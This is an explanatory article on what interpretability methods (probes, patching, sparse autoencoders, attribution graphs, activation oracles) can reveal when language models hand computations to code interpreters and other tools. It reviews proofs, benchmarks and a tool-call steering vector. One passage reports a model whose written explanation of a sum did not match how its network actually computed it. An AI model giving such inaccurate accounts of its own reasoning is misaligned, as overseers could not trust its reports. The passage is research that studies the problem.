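# What interpretability can say about results a language model gets from code interpreters and other tools

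## What happens when a language model hands a computation to a tool?

A language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and many can also use tools. They can write and run a program, search the web, send a problem to a solver or put a question to another model, and then base their answer on the results. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a model does from the numbers inside its network. Tool use limits what this research can explain, because the computation that determines an answer may run outside that network.

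The boundary between what the model computes and what the tool computes matters to anyone who has to check an AI system's answer or decide how far to trust it. How the model and tool are connected determines where that boundary lies and what evidence exists on each side.

### Tokens, forward passes and activations

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be short words, pieces of longer words, single digits or groups of digits. The network takes in a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that could come next. Each run from input to prediction is called a forward pass. The software uses the probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so an answer of 200 tokens takes about 200 forward passes. The context is everything the network takes in on a given pass, from the developer's instructions to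 the words the model has already written.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. For each token position the stream holds a long list of numbers. Each layer makes two additions to it. Attention heads move information between positions, and a component called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. If h is the stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

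h′ = h + Attention(h)

and passes on

h′ + MLP(h′).

The state of the stream after the last layer gives the prediction. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations, while its weights are set in training and stay the same from one conversation to the next. Deployed systems normally discard activations soon after the reply, but anyone who has the weights and the exact text can recover them, apart from small rounding differences, by running the text through the network again. Each forward pass does a limited amount of work because the network has a fixed number of layers. Tools provably extend what a model can do.

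### The tool loop

A language model only produces tokens. Ordinary software around it runs programs, opens files and sends requests over a network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the harness and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. Many engineers call the harness the scaffold. It builds the prompts, processes the model's output, runs the tools and keeps track of the task, repeating this cycle without a person stepping in.

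*OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the loop. Each tool has a name, some documentation, an optional list of parameters, and an executable function. The scaffold places the name, documentation and any parameters in the context with the user's question. The model then generates text, which may include a tool call that names a tool and gives its arguments. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the function on those arguments and appends the result, called the return, to the context. The model continues from the longer context with either another call or a final answer.

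In this scheme, the model works from a description of the tool, and the executable function never enters the context. The return arrives as text and becomes tokens like any others in the context. Only the wording and markers around a number distinguish one that came from a solver from one that the user typed. Delegated computation is the work done between the call and the return. The transcript is the full sequence of prompts, model text, calls and returns.

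### One multiplication, step by step

Suppose a user asks for 48,217 × 90,653 and the scaffold offers Python as a tool. The exchange then runs as follows.

| Step | Where it happens | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software assembles the instructions, the tool description and the question | Scaffold | Transcript |
| 2. The model writes `print(48217 * 90653)` | Weights | Activations, transcript |
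| 3. Software detects the call, halts generation and passes the code on | Scaffold | Execution log, if the developer keeps one |
| 4. Python multiplies the two numbers | Interpreter | None for the multiplication itself; the log holds the code and the output |
| 5. Software pastes 4371015701 into the context | Scaffold | Transcript |
| 6. The model writes that the product is 4,371,015,701 | Weights | Activations, transcript |

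In step 2, the network has to treat the request as a multiplication, produce a call instead of an answer, copy ten digits in the right order and choose the right operator. It does all of this in forward passes, so each part leaves activations. A mistake here carries through to the final answer. If the model swapped two digits and wrote 48271, the interpreter would return, without an error message, 4,375,910,963, which looks as plausible as the correct product.

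Step 4 determines the answer but leaves the least detailed record. The processor multiplies in binary, and ordinary logs do not keep the partial products and carries. That matters little for this calculation, because rerunning the same line of Python gives the same result. A program that draws random numbers, reads a file that has since changed or fetches a live web page may give a different result when rerun.

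By step 6 the model has processed the digits of the product as part of its context, so they are present in its activations, but the multiplication that produced them is not. The user also cannot tell from the final sentence where its number came from. A model may have its own answer, meaning one that it would give, or has already computed, without the tool. If that answer matched the tool's result, the final sentence would be the same whichever one the model used.

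### From a research technique to a standard feature

Researchers began handing arithmetic to an interpreter because language models' mistakes add up over long calculations. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time will get through fifty additions without a mistake less than 1% of the time. They prompted models to write the steps as a Python program, which an interpreter then ran, using a library to solve equations where needed. Accuracy was around 12% higher on average than when models were prompted to reason and calculate in words.

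Gao, Madaan and colleagues published nearly the same idea in the same month, November 2022, in *PAL* (program-aided language models). They tested it by putting numbers of up to seven digits into a standard set of school word problems. When the model worked in words, the share it solved fell from 65.6% to just over 20%. When it wrote programs, the share fell only from 72% to about 61%. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the model's written reasoning was almost identical for the small and the large numbers, which suggests that the main failure was in the arithmetic.

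In the PAL experiments, the result never went back to the model. The program ran once, after the model had finished writing, and its output was the answer. The trace above would have stopped at step 4, so there would be no activations to study after the program returned its result. Chen and colleagues did feed results back to the model for one set of multiple-choice questions. In one question, the program returned 2.05 hours as the time until two trains met, and the model still had to convert that to a clock time.

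In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) moved the tool call into the middle of a sentence. When their model produced a marker showing that a result should come next, software paused generation, ran the tool, inserted the response and let generation continue. To train the model, they had it propose calls at many points in ordinary text, ran the calls, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict by a set margin. In *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting*, a 2022 survey revised in 2023, Qiao, Ou and colleagues classified all three methods as external engines.

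In 2026, running code is an ordinary feature of language model products. OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* documentation shows how developers can switch it on with a few lines in a request. A model such as GPT-6 Astra can then write Python, run it in a sealed-off virtual machine and, if the code fails, rewrite it until it runs. The output includes a separate item for the call, which identifies the machine that ran it. The machine expires after 20 minutes without use, and its files and variables cannot be recovered, so a developer who wants to reconstruct a computation later has to save the material before then.

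Developers now also train models specifically for this loop. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes a common two-stage recipe. In the first stage, the model learns from worked examples that contain text, code and interpreter outputs. The training objective excludes the outputs, so the model practices writing code but not predicting what the code will return. In the second stage, the model works with a live interpreter and receives a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the reference answer and −1 otherwise. Neither stage requires the model to compute the delegated result itself, though neither prevents it from doing so.

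### Four kinds of tool

What lies behind step 4 varies a good deal, and so does what an outsider can find out about it.

Some tools are fixed programs, such as calculators and equation solvers. People wrote them, the same code runs on every call, and often anyone can read the source. Their results can still mislead a reader who does not know the program's rules. The calculator in the Toolformer experiments rounded every result to two decimal places, so 400 / 1400 came back as 0.29, with no indication that digits were missing.

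Code that the model has just written is different because nobody has tested it. The transcript holds the full text, so a person can read it and run it again. But *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that an interpreter executes a wrong program faithfully and doesn't catch errors made in translating the problem into code. The program can also mislead readers about where the difficult step took place. One of the worked examples from Gao and colleagues lists vegetables, furniture and fridges, and asks how many vegetables there are. The program contains a table of the vegetables only, and Python adds up the quantities to get seven. When a model writes such a program, it separates the vegetables from the other items in its own forward passes, before the interpreter does the addition.

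A remote service, such as a search engine or a company database, runs on someone else's machines. The transcript shows the request and the reply, but not the code and data behind them, which the operator may change between calls. Hallinan and colleagues give two reasons why a tool may be hard to understand. It may behave predictably but be poorly documented, a problem that better documentation solves. Or it may be so complex that even its maker cannot predict how it will handle every case. They put search engines and tools built on language models in the second group.

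A tool can also be another model. Toolformer already used separate language models for question answering and translation, the latter with 600 million weights. In these cases the delegated computation does produce activations, but in a different network. Researchers can study those activations if they have the second model's weights, but if they use the model through a commercial service, they normally see only the request and the reply.

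Real systems mix these freely. In a single call, a script the model just wrote may load a solver that has been in use for years and then query a remote database.

### Five ways to read activations

Interpretability researchers have a range of methods for studying the steps that the model computes itself. Some methods show that certain information is present in the network at a certain point, but this evidence is correlational and doesn't establish that the information affects the output. Other methods test for causal effects by changing the activations and measuring how the output changes.

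A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that researchers train to read one property from activations. In the multiplication example, they might collect activations from just before the model begins its reply, label each case by whether a tool call followed, and train a probe to predict the label. High accuracy shows that the information is in the activations but not that the model uses it, as Barez and colleagues stress, because the information may have no effect on later layers and the probe may have picked up something that merely accompanies the property. One safeguard is to train the same probe on random labels and compare the two accuracies. Testing whether the model uses the information requires an intervention, such as erasing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether behaviour changes.

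Activation patching is causal from the start. Researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another and see whether the output changes. They could run the model on 48,217 × 90,653 and again on 48,217 + 90,653, copy the activations of one layer from the addition run into the multiplication run, and check whether the model now writes a plus sign in its code. The effect is the difference

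M(original run) − M(patched run),

where M is a score such as the model's preference for one operator over the other. The inference still depends on assumptions, which *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to disclose them, spells out. They include that the patched components account for all the causal pathways, that the patch does not set off circuits that would otherwise lie dormant, and that the score reflects the property the researchers care about.

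Sparse autoencoders address a different problem, which is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. The standard training objective is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strength of the active directions. Each direction is a feature, and ideally stands for one concept, such as multiplication. Researchers or software name a feature by looking at the passages that activate it most, so the name is based on correlation. To test whether the feature has a causal effect, researchers strengthen or suppress it and watch the output. Barez and colleagues caution that many features may be non-causal or illusory.

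An attribution graph is a partial map of how a model's features led to one output token. To build one, researchers replace the MLPs with a more readable approximation, run a single prompt, and calculate how much each active feature contributed directly to later features and to the output. A graph for the multiplication sign in step 2 might run from features for the two long numbers, through a feature for the user's request, to the sign itself. The links describe causal influence within the approximation, so researchers need to confirm the important ones by intervening in the original model. The standard procedure also holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one part of the context over another. Behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains hard to map this way.

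Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models, called activation oracles, to take another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them in words. The activations go into placeholder positions in a prompt, followed by a plain-language question. The researchers trained the oracles on about a million examples and deliberately tested them on tasks unlike the training. In one test, the target models had learned to hint at a secret word without ever stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, against 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

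Because an oracle's answers are fluent, people may trust them more than that record supports. According to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), the developers of one oracle acknowledged that it often answers even when its confidence is low. Barez and colleagues report that an oracle may also reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and infer its answer from the prompt, without reading anything about the model's computation. An oracle's answers are correlational evidence, and researchers can reasonably use them to decide what to test by intervention.

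All five methods need activations to analyze. Steps 2 and 6 of the multiplication produce them, but step 4, which runs in the Python interpreter, does not. An attribution graph could trace the last digits of the reply back to the digits the interpreter returned, but no further, because its links can't pass through the interpreter. This limit also matters for the argument that AI systems are safer because people can inspect and train their weights.

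## Why can some results not be found in the model's activations?

Language models do some computations in their own weights, and researchers have traced a few of these closely. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graph is a good example of how activations can explain a result that the model computes itself.

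### A sum that the weights compute

In the graph, the model computes the sum along two paths at once. One path estimates the sum's rough size. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds only the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that works like an entry in a memorised addition table and promotes sums ending in 5. The paths then combine, and the model writes 95.

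The researchers also tested the table entry by intervention. The same feature is active in texts that contain no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The correct year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph for that conversation contained the same two paths as before and no sign of the schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learned to explain sums by imitating written explanations and learned to add by a separate process. The researchers could tell from the activations, but not from the transcript alone, that the model's explanation was wrong. However,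 the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found 28 neurons in one layer of the open model Llama-3.1-8B that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. When asked which month comes six months after August, the model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and converts 14 to February in later layers. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into plain addition prompts, the model wrote the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases.

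In both studies, the network contained a chain of steps from the inputs to the result, but for some delegated computations no such chain can exist.

### A proof about guessing

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that tools extend what a language model can do. Their proof concerns the texts a model can produce, and it rests on two definitions. Let p(y|x) be the probability that a model, given the prompt x, produces the text y, which includes any tool calls and returns. The support of the model is the set of all texts it could possibly produce:

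supp(p) = {y : p(y|x) > 0}.

The empirical support leaves out texts that are too improbable to matter, using a threshold ε greater than zero:

supp_ε(p) = {y : p(y|x) ≥ ε}.

According to the theorem, for some threshold and some family of problems, the empirical support of a model without a tool is a strict subset of the empirical support of the same model with one. The first step of the proof is to argue that adding the tool removes nothing from the model's empirical support, because the model can always generate text without using it. The second step is to construct a text that only the model with the tool has a realistic chance of producing.

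The construction uses a random oracle, an idealised function H that gives every new input a random string of m bits and gives the same string again whenever the input recurs. Cryptographers use random oracles as stand-ins for hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short, random-looking code called a digest. Suppose the task is to report H(x). A model with access to H calls it and copies the result. A model without access can only guess among 2^m equally likely strings. If y* is a text that contains the correct string, p is the model with the tool and q the model without it, then

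q(y*|x) = p(y*|x) · 2^−m.

For m = 128, a text y* that the first model produces half the time has a probability of about 1.5 × 10^−39 under the second. With any threshold between those two probabilities, such as one in a million, y* is in the first model's empirical support but not the second's.

Lin and Xu also conclude that the full support expands, but the proof does not establish this, because 10^−39 is not zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, whose framework Lin and Xu adapted, point out that a model's output layer normally gives every token a positive probability. Every finite text that the generation rules permit is therefore in the full support even without a tool. A tool moves some texts from negligible to usable probability.

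The argument that the tool removes no solutions also has a gap. It works for the full support, where any positive probability is enough. But a model that has learned to use its tool assigns less probability to solutions without it, and some of those may fall below the threshold. Neither problem affects the core of the proof, which is that a model without the oracle has no practical way to produce H(x).

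### From guessing to probing

Lin and Xu do not discuss interpretability, but their argument carries over to it. Let A stand for all the model's activations up to the moment the return arrives. They depend on the weights and on the tokens in the context so far. If H(x) appeared neither in the training data nor earlier in the context, A is statistically independent of H(x). So for any probe g,

P[g(A) = H(x)] = 2^−m,

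and a probe that tries to read a single bit will be right half the time. The same limit applies to sparse autoencoder features and to activation oracles, since their outputs are also functions of the activations. A larger probe or more training examples would not help, because the information is not there to be read.

Once the tool returns its result, a probe may be able to read the m bits from the model's activations. But as with the multiplication in Python, the work that produced them happens outside the model and leaves no activations. If a person secretly replaced the tool and typed the same characters, every activation would be the same. Activations can therefore show what the result contains and what the model does with it, but they hold no more information about its origin than the text of the request and the result.

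When the model has written the program itself, its activations may well represent the method it meant the program to follow. That representation is evidence about the plan, but an undetected bug can make the execution differ from it.

### Memorised, computable and unknowable hashes

The argument about random oracles applies less strictly to real hash functions, because they are fixed procedures. The tests in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) include a request for the digest of "hello" under MD5, a widely known hash function. A model may have memorised this digest, in which case the weights hold the answer and a probe might find it before any tool call. The hardest questions involve five custom functions with non-standard constants, whose outputs no model can know. The argument applies to these almost unchanged, as long as their definitions are not in the context.

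The MD5 digest of a new string falls between the two. The string is in the context and the procedure is public, so a model has everything it needs to work out the digest. Pai and Xian (2026) showed in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* that this is possible but laborious. MD5 updates four 32-bit numbers over 64 rounds, and they divided this work into 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones. Even at 99% accuracy per step, a model would complete all 196 correctly only about 14% of the time.

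In the researchers' first set-up, ordinary code did the arithmetic, and the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to make the calls in order and carry the four numbers from one to the next. On one hosting service, 34 runs produced a hash digest, and 21 of those digests were correct. Another 71 runs, some of them aborted development runs, never produced one. The researchers then replaced the code with a second copy of the model, which worked out each operation three times and returned the majority answer. The two copies computed the hash without an exact arithmetic tool. Success collapsed when the researchers removed the first model's earlier reasoning from its context, which suggests the computation depended on intermediate work the model had written down.

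For MD5, then, 2^−m is no longer a strict limit, because a powerful enough probe could read the input string from the activations and compute the digest itself. That wouldn't show that the network had computed it, which is what matters for interpretability. The network is very unlikely to have done so by the time the model writes a one-line call to a hashing library, because each of MD5's 64 steps needs the result of the one before and a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. However, the random-oracle proof doesn't rule it out.

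### The cost of writing a computation out

Length is the main obstacle to doing such work in text. Lin and Xu illustrate the point with a loop:

```
for i in range(N):
    check(i)
```

The program takes a few dozen tokens to write however large N is, but a model that works in words has to write out every check. If each check takes ten tokens, ten million checks take 100 million tokens. The models in Lin and Xu's experiments could write at most 16,384 tokens per response, enough for about 1,600 checks.

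Every token requires a forward pass, so a model that generates fewer tokens leaves fewer activations to study. If a model wrote out the whole loop, it would run about 100 million forward passes, and researchers could in principle examine the activations from any step. When it delegates the loop, it runs only a few dozen passes, which cover writing the program.

Lin and Xu turn this into a second theorem. They treat texts that carry out the same algorithm as one strategy and call a strategy feasible under a budget of B tokens if the model can produce at least one version that fits, counting the prompt and all traffic with the tool. As printed, the theorem says that there is a problem size n_B such that, for any budget B, the model with the tool has strictly more feasible strategies. The argument does not work in that order. At a fixed size of 1,000 checks, a budget of 20,000 tokens would be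 plenty for a model without tools. The problem size has to depend on the budget:

for every B there is an n_B such that, at size n_B, the model with the tool has strictly more feasible strategies.

The proof does choose the size after the budget, so the mistake is in the wording.

The number of tokens in a program stays constant as the problem grows only if the input data is already in the interpreter. In another of the paper's examples, a single line of code solves 1,000 linear equations, but that line assumes the interpreter already holds the million coefficients. If the coefficients have to pass through the context, they use tokens too.

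The theorem is also about algorithms, and a model may reach the same answer with a different algorithm. A model without tools cannot sum the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000,000 by writing out every addition, but it can use the formula N(N + 1)/2. A long loop in a tool call is therefore weak evidence that the model had no other way to get the result.

### How much further models get with tools

To measure the effect, Lin and Xu used reinforcement learning to train the open model Qwen3-8B to use Python on 10,000 mathematics problems. They compared its pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, with that of Qwen3-8B working in text. The test problems came from two years of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and from Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 especially hard competition problems.

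| Problems | Text, 1 attempt | Python, 1 attempt | Text, 256 attempts | Python, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 78.3% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8% | 68.4% | 86.7% | 96.7% |
| Omni-MATH-512 | 35.9% | 51.3% | 68.4% | 82.0% |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems. The Omni-MATH result is stronger evidence. The model with Python solved about 79 problems (15.4%) that the other model never solved, and failed on about 9 (1.8%) that the other did solve. Models trained by reinforcement learning without tools tend to lose more problems than they gain. In one comparison by Wu and colleagues, which used other models and problems, the trained model gained 48 questions and lost 175.

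The comparison does not isolate the tool's effect, however, because the model with Python had been through reinforcement learning, while the text-only baseline appears to be plain Qwen3-8B. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) separated the two effects by testing Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning, each time with and without running code. Code raised pass@k on all four problem sets, and with many attempts, the model with code but no reinforcement learning did best. This suggests that the interpreter, rather than the training, widens the range of problems the model can solve.

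Python helps with more than arithmetic. On the most abstract problems in Omni-MATH-512, the model with Python was still about 9% ahead of the model without it at 256 attempts. In one problem from Lin and Xu, the model had to count the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon fits inside a circle. It derived an equation in words, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs. The interpreter returned 940, and the model gave that as its answer. The model's activations could help explain how it derived the equation, which took the mathematical insight, but the counting happened in Python.

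A model that delegates work to a tool also leaves less text to examine. Bai and colleagues trained a model to use code, and it averaged 1,726 tokens per response on three sets of competition problems and got 34.4% right. A model of similar size that reasoned at length in words averaged 13,831 tokens and got 44.7% right.

### When only the memory is outside

A tool can help a model solve more problems even if the tool calculates nothing. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state space models, an alternative to transformers that compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. They proved that such a model must fail on long enough problems if it can only reason in text or make a single tool call, because the number of likely answers grows with the length of the problem while the number of possible memory states stays the same. When the model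 adds random numbers, its error rate approaches 100% as the numbers get longer.

The same kind of model can learn any computable task of this type, at any length, if it has suitable training data and can call an external memory as many times as it needs. In the experiments, a state space model called Mamba trained on additions of up to five digits and then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. A transformer with the same training did not manage longer sums. Mamba did less well on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. After training on puzzles with up to eight disks, it solved 49% of those with twelve.

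In the addition experiment, the tool only moved pointers along the text and read back the token at each position. The model added each pair of digits and kept track of the carry, so each of those steps left activations. But the complete sum built up in the output, and the model never needed to hold all 1,000 digits at once. A researcher who searched the activations at any one moment for the whole sum could miss it, even though the model did all the arithmetic.

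### Tasks a model can do either way

Many delegated tasks fall between a two-digit sum and a random oracle, and whether the activations contain their results depends as much on the model's training as on the task. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning fails to teach a model to multiply two four-digit numbers. A model succeeded after training with implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps so that the network has to do them internally. Its attention heads selected the right pairs of digits and stored partial products for later use. So the product of 48,217 and 90,653 might exist in one model's activations before Python returns it and be absent from another's. An outsider can't tell from a correct answer which kind of model produced it because, as the paper notes, some commercial models that multiply correctly may be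 using a tool.

Activations can contain information about the correct answer even when the model gives a wrong one. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) had the small model Gemma 2 2B add three-digit numbers, and chose 800 sums so that it got about half of them wrong. They trained probes on the activations just before the answer. In the later layers, some probes could predict the first digit of the answer the model was about to give, and others the first digit of the correct answer, each with over 90% accuracy.

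A probe might succeed at the second task by reading the two numbers and adding them itself, as with MD5. To check, Sun and colleagues looked at layer 5, where probes could already read the digits of both numbers with 88% to 100% accuracy. Probes for the correct sum did well only in much deeper layers, so they seem to rely on something the network computes after layer 5. The researchers cautiously conclude that the activations contain partial and noisy information about the correct result, which the model does not always turn into the correct output. The same test would show chance accuracy at every layer for the output of a random oracle.

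Feucht and colleagues found a similar gap by intervening on the model's activations. Llama-3.1-8B gave the wrong month for questions such as "Which month comes twenty months after October?" When the researchers copied activations from those failed questions into plain addition prompts, the model wrote the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time. In those cases, it had computed the sum but failed to convert it into a month.

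A model that writes `print(36 + 59)` may already have 95 in its activations, and it may rely on that number even when the tool returns a different one. Probing for the model's own answer is best done before the tool returns its result, because afterwards the context also contains the tool's digits. If the tool returns 95, a probe for 95 will then succeed whether or not the model had worked it out.

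## What do activations reveal before a tool is called?

Researchers have learned more about the first step toward a tool call, the choice between calling a tool and replying directly, than about any later step. In several open models, they can now often reverse that choice by adding a single vector to the activations.

### Prompts that differ by one verb

*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) examines how a model chooses between calling a tool and replying in text. Gong, Han and colleagues studied this choice mainly in Qwen3-8B, an open model with 36 layers. They switched off its written reasoning, so the first token of a reply was either ordinary text or a special marker that opens a tool call. The model called a tool when the marker was the most probable first token. Activation patching is well suited to studying a single output like this.

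Agent prompts often run to hundreds of tokens, and many parts of them could affect whether the model calls a tool. The researchers looked for a small change that would reverse this choice and found one in coding tasks. Each prompt offered the model one tool, which writes a file, and made a request such as "Save the function body in solve.py", followed by a description of the function. The model called the tool, but when the researchers changed only "Save" to "Explore", it wrote text instead.

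The researchers used five action verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They kept 500 pairs that showed the contrast, using 300 to develop the method and 200 to test it. Because they selected the pairs for this contrast, the pairs are good for finding the mechanism but can't show how often a single verb makes the difference in ordinary use.

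To find which activations determine whether the model calls the tool, the researchers patched activations from each action prompt into its paired analysis prompt, one layer and one token position at a time. In the early layers, the patch had its effect at the verb. In later layers, the effect moved to the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its response. At layer 24, replacing the activations at that one position made the model call the tool on every held-out analysis prompt.

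### The tool-call vector

Patching copies everything at the chosen position, including details of the particular task. To isolate what the pairs had in common, Gong and colleagues averaged the differences between them. Let h(x) be the residual stream that enters layer 24 at the last position of prompt x, and let aᵢ and dᵢ be the action and analysis prompts in pair i. The tool-call vector is

μ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h(aᵢ) − h(dᵢ)].

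The researchers then ran the model on new prompts and changed the stream only at that point, to h(d) + μ for analysis prompts and h(a) − μ for action prompts. Adding μ raised the share of analysis prompts that led to a tool call from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it lowered the share for action prompts from 100% to 0%. In a separate control experiment, a random vector of the same length as μ triggered calls on 18.7% of analysis prompts and stopped them on 2.3% of action prompts. The direction clearly matters, though a change of that size has some effect even in a random direction.

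The vector came from prompts about writing files, but it also worked for web searches, database queries and emails once the researchers adjusted its length. It reversed all 300 choices they tested in each direction.

A harder test used τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. The telecom conversations in this test were about 5,000 to 16,000 tokens long and offered the model 16 to 43 tools. The researchers applied the original vector without adjusting it at 200 points where the model had replied in text and 199 where it had called a tool.

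| Change to Qwen3-8B's activations | Tool-call vector | Random vector |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract: share of calls that became text | 36.7% | 1.5% |
| Add: share of text replies that became calls | 70.0% | 0.0% |

The vector therefore affects the choice in realistic tasks too, but the model still made nearly two-thirds of the calls after it was subtracted. Either other directions also supported those calls, or the vector was too short to cancel the state that led to them. The researchers repeated the experiment in six more models, fitting a vector to each. Subtracting the vector stopped between 61.3% and 97.0% of calls. Adding it had less consistent effects, producing calls in 92.0% of cases in Mistral-Small-3.2-24B but only 7.5% in Qwen3.5-4B, even though the vector for Qwen3.5-4B came from conversations in the same benchmark.

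Some requests, such as questions that begin "Is it true that", imply that a tool would help without asking for any action. On 160 such requests, subtracting the vector stopped 93.1% of Qwen3-8B's calls, and subtracting it at 1.5 times the strength stopped all of them. At that higher strength, a random vector stopped 16.2%. But in Qwen3.5-9B a random vector stopped 73.8%, so a large change to the activations can disrupt calls whatever its direction.

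In the multiplication example, this kind of analysis could help explain why the model started a call to Python. It would not explain why the model wrote a multiplication sign or show whether it copied the digits correctly. Gong and colleagues scored only the first token and did not test whether the model then picked the right tool, supplied valid arguments or completed the task.

### A default to call

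The experiments suggest that the model tends to call the tool by default and that some requests suppress the call, not that verbs such as "write" trigger it. The researchers divided the standing instructions in the prompt into role instructions, a description of the tool and a format template that specifies how to write a call. They removed these parts in turn and measured the average probability that the reply would open with a call. Neutral requests used verbs such as "consider" and "handle".

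| Parts present in the prompt | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool description | below 0.000001 | below 0.000001 |

The format template makes the model call a tool by default. This is partly expected, because the template introduces the marker that the researchers counted. But with the template alone, the model opened a call for almost any request, even though the prompt described no tool. Adding the tool description made the choice depend much more on what the user had asked. The default also required a task, since empty messages, greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls.

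The researchers used transcoders to see how analysis requests overcome the default. Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they approximate an MLP's output as a sum of features. The researchers examined layers 20 to 23, where most of the difference along the vector builds up. Features more active on analysis prompts contributed nearly twice as much to the difference as features more active on action prompts. One of the analysis features promoted words such as "none", "neither" and "nothing".

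When the researchers switched off five of these suppressing features, out of 655,360 in the four layers, the share of analysis prompts that led to a call rose from 3.0% to 25.5%. When they switched off five randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the share was 2.5%. The vector therefore seems to reflect mainly the absence of a signal that no tool is needed. This explanation is incomplete, because the model still responded to about three-quarters of the prompts with text, and the researchers have not traced how the request and the tool description affect the suppressing features.

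The tool also affects which requests suppress a call. With the file-writing tool, "Review" led to a call in 4% of cases and "Write" in 100%. With a tool for submitting reviews, "Review" led to a call in 100% of cases and "Write" in 34%. The model's choice depends on how well the request fits the tool, so a fixed list of verbs would not predict it.

### Predicting whether the model needs the tool

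A model may call a tool for a problem it could have solved alone. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* examines whether a model's activations contain information about its need for a tool before it begins to reply. The tasks are calculations, factual questions and procedures such as tracing the output of a program. Each type ranges from easy to nearly impossible without a tool.

The researchers had each of six models attempt every task without tools. They labelled the tool necessary for that model and task if the model failed and unnecessary if it succeeded, so the same task could have different labels for different models. They then trained a linear probe for each model on 900 tasks, using activations from every layer at the last token of the prompt, and tested it on 2,250 others.

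They measured the probe's accuracy by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple interpretation. If s is the probe's score, and we pick at random one task where the tool was necessary and one where it was not, then

AUROC = P[s(necessary) > s(unnecessary)].

Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probes scored between 0.89, for Qwen3-1.7B, and 0.96, for Qwen3-14B.

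The models' behaviour did not match this accuracy. Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-8B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it almost stopped producing valid calls, and its accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. The probe for that model still had an AUROC of 0.93.

The researchers started each reply with a sentence that matched the probe's prediction, such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Across the six models, this reduced tool calls by 38% on average and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, although Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points. In a version of Qwen3-4B, the probe gave somewhat better guidance than asking the model whether it needed a tool. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the question.

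The probe could rely on surface cues that tend to accompany failure, such as very long numbers, so its success may not show that the models "know" when they need tools, in the title's wording. As a partial check, the researchers trained another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. It did slightly worse at one comparable setting, but neither probe was consistently better, and the researchers acknowledge they have not ruled out surface cues. When they applied a probe trained on their own tasks to six existing question sets, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

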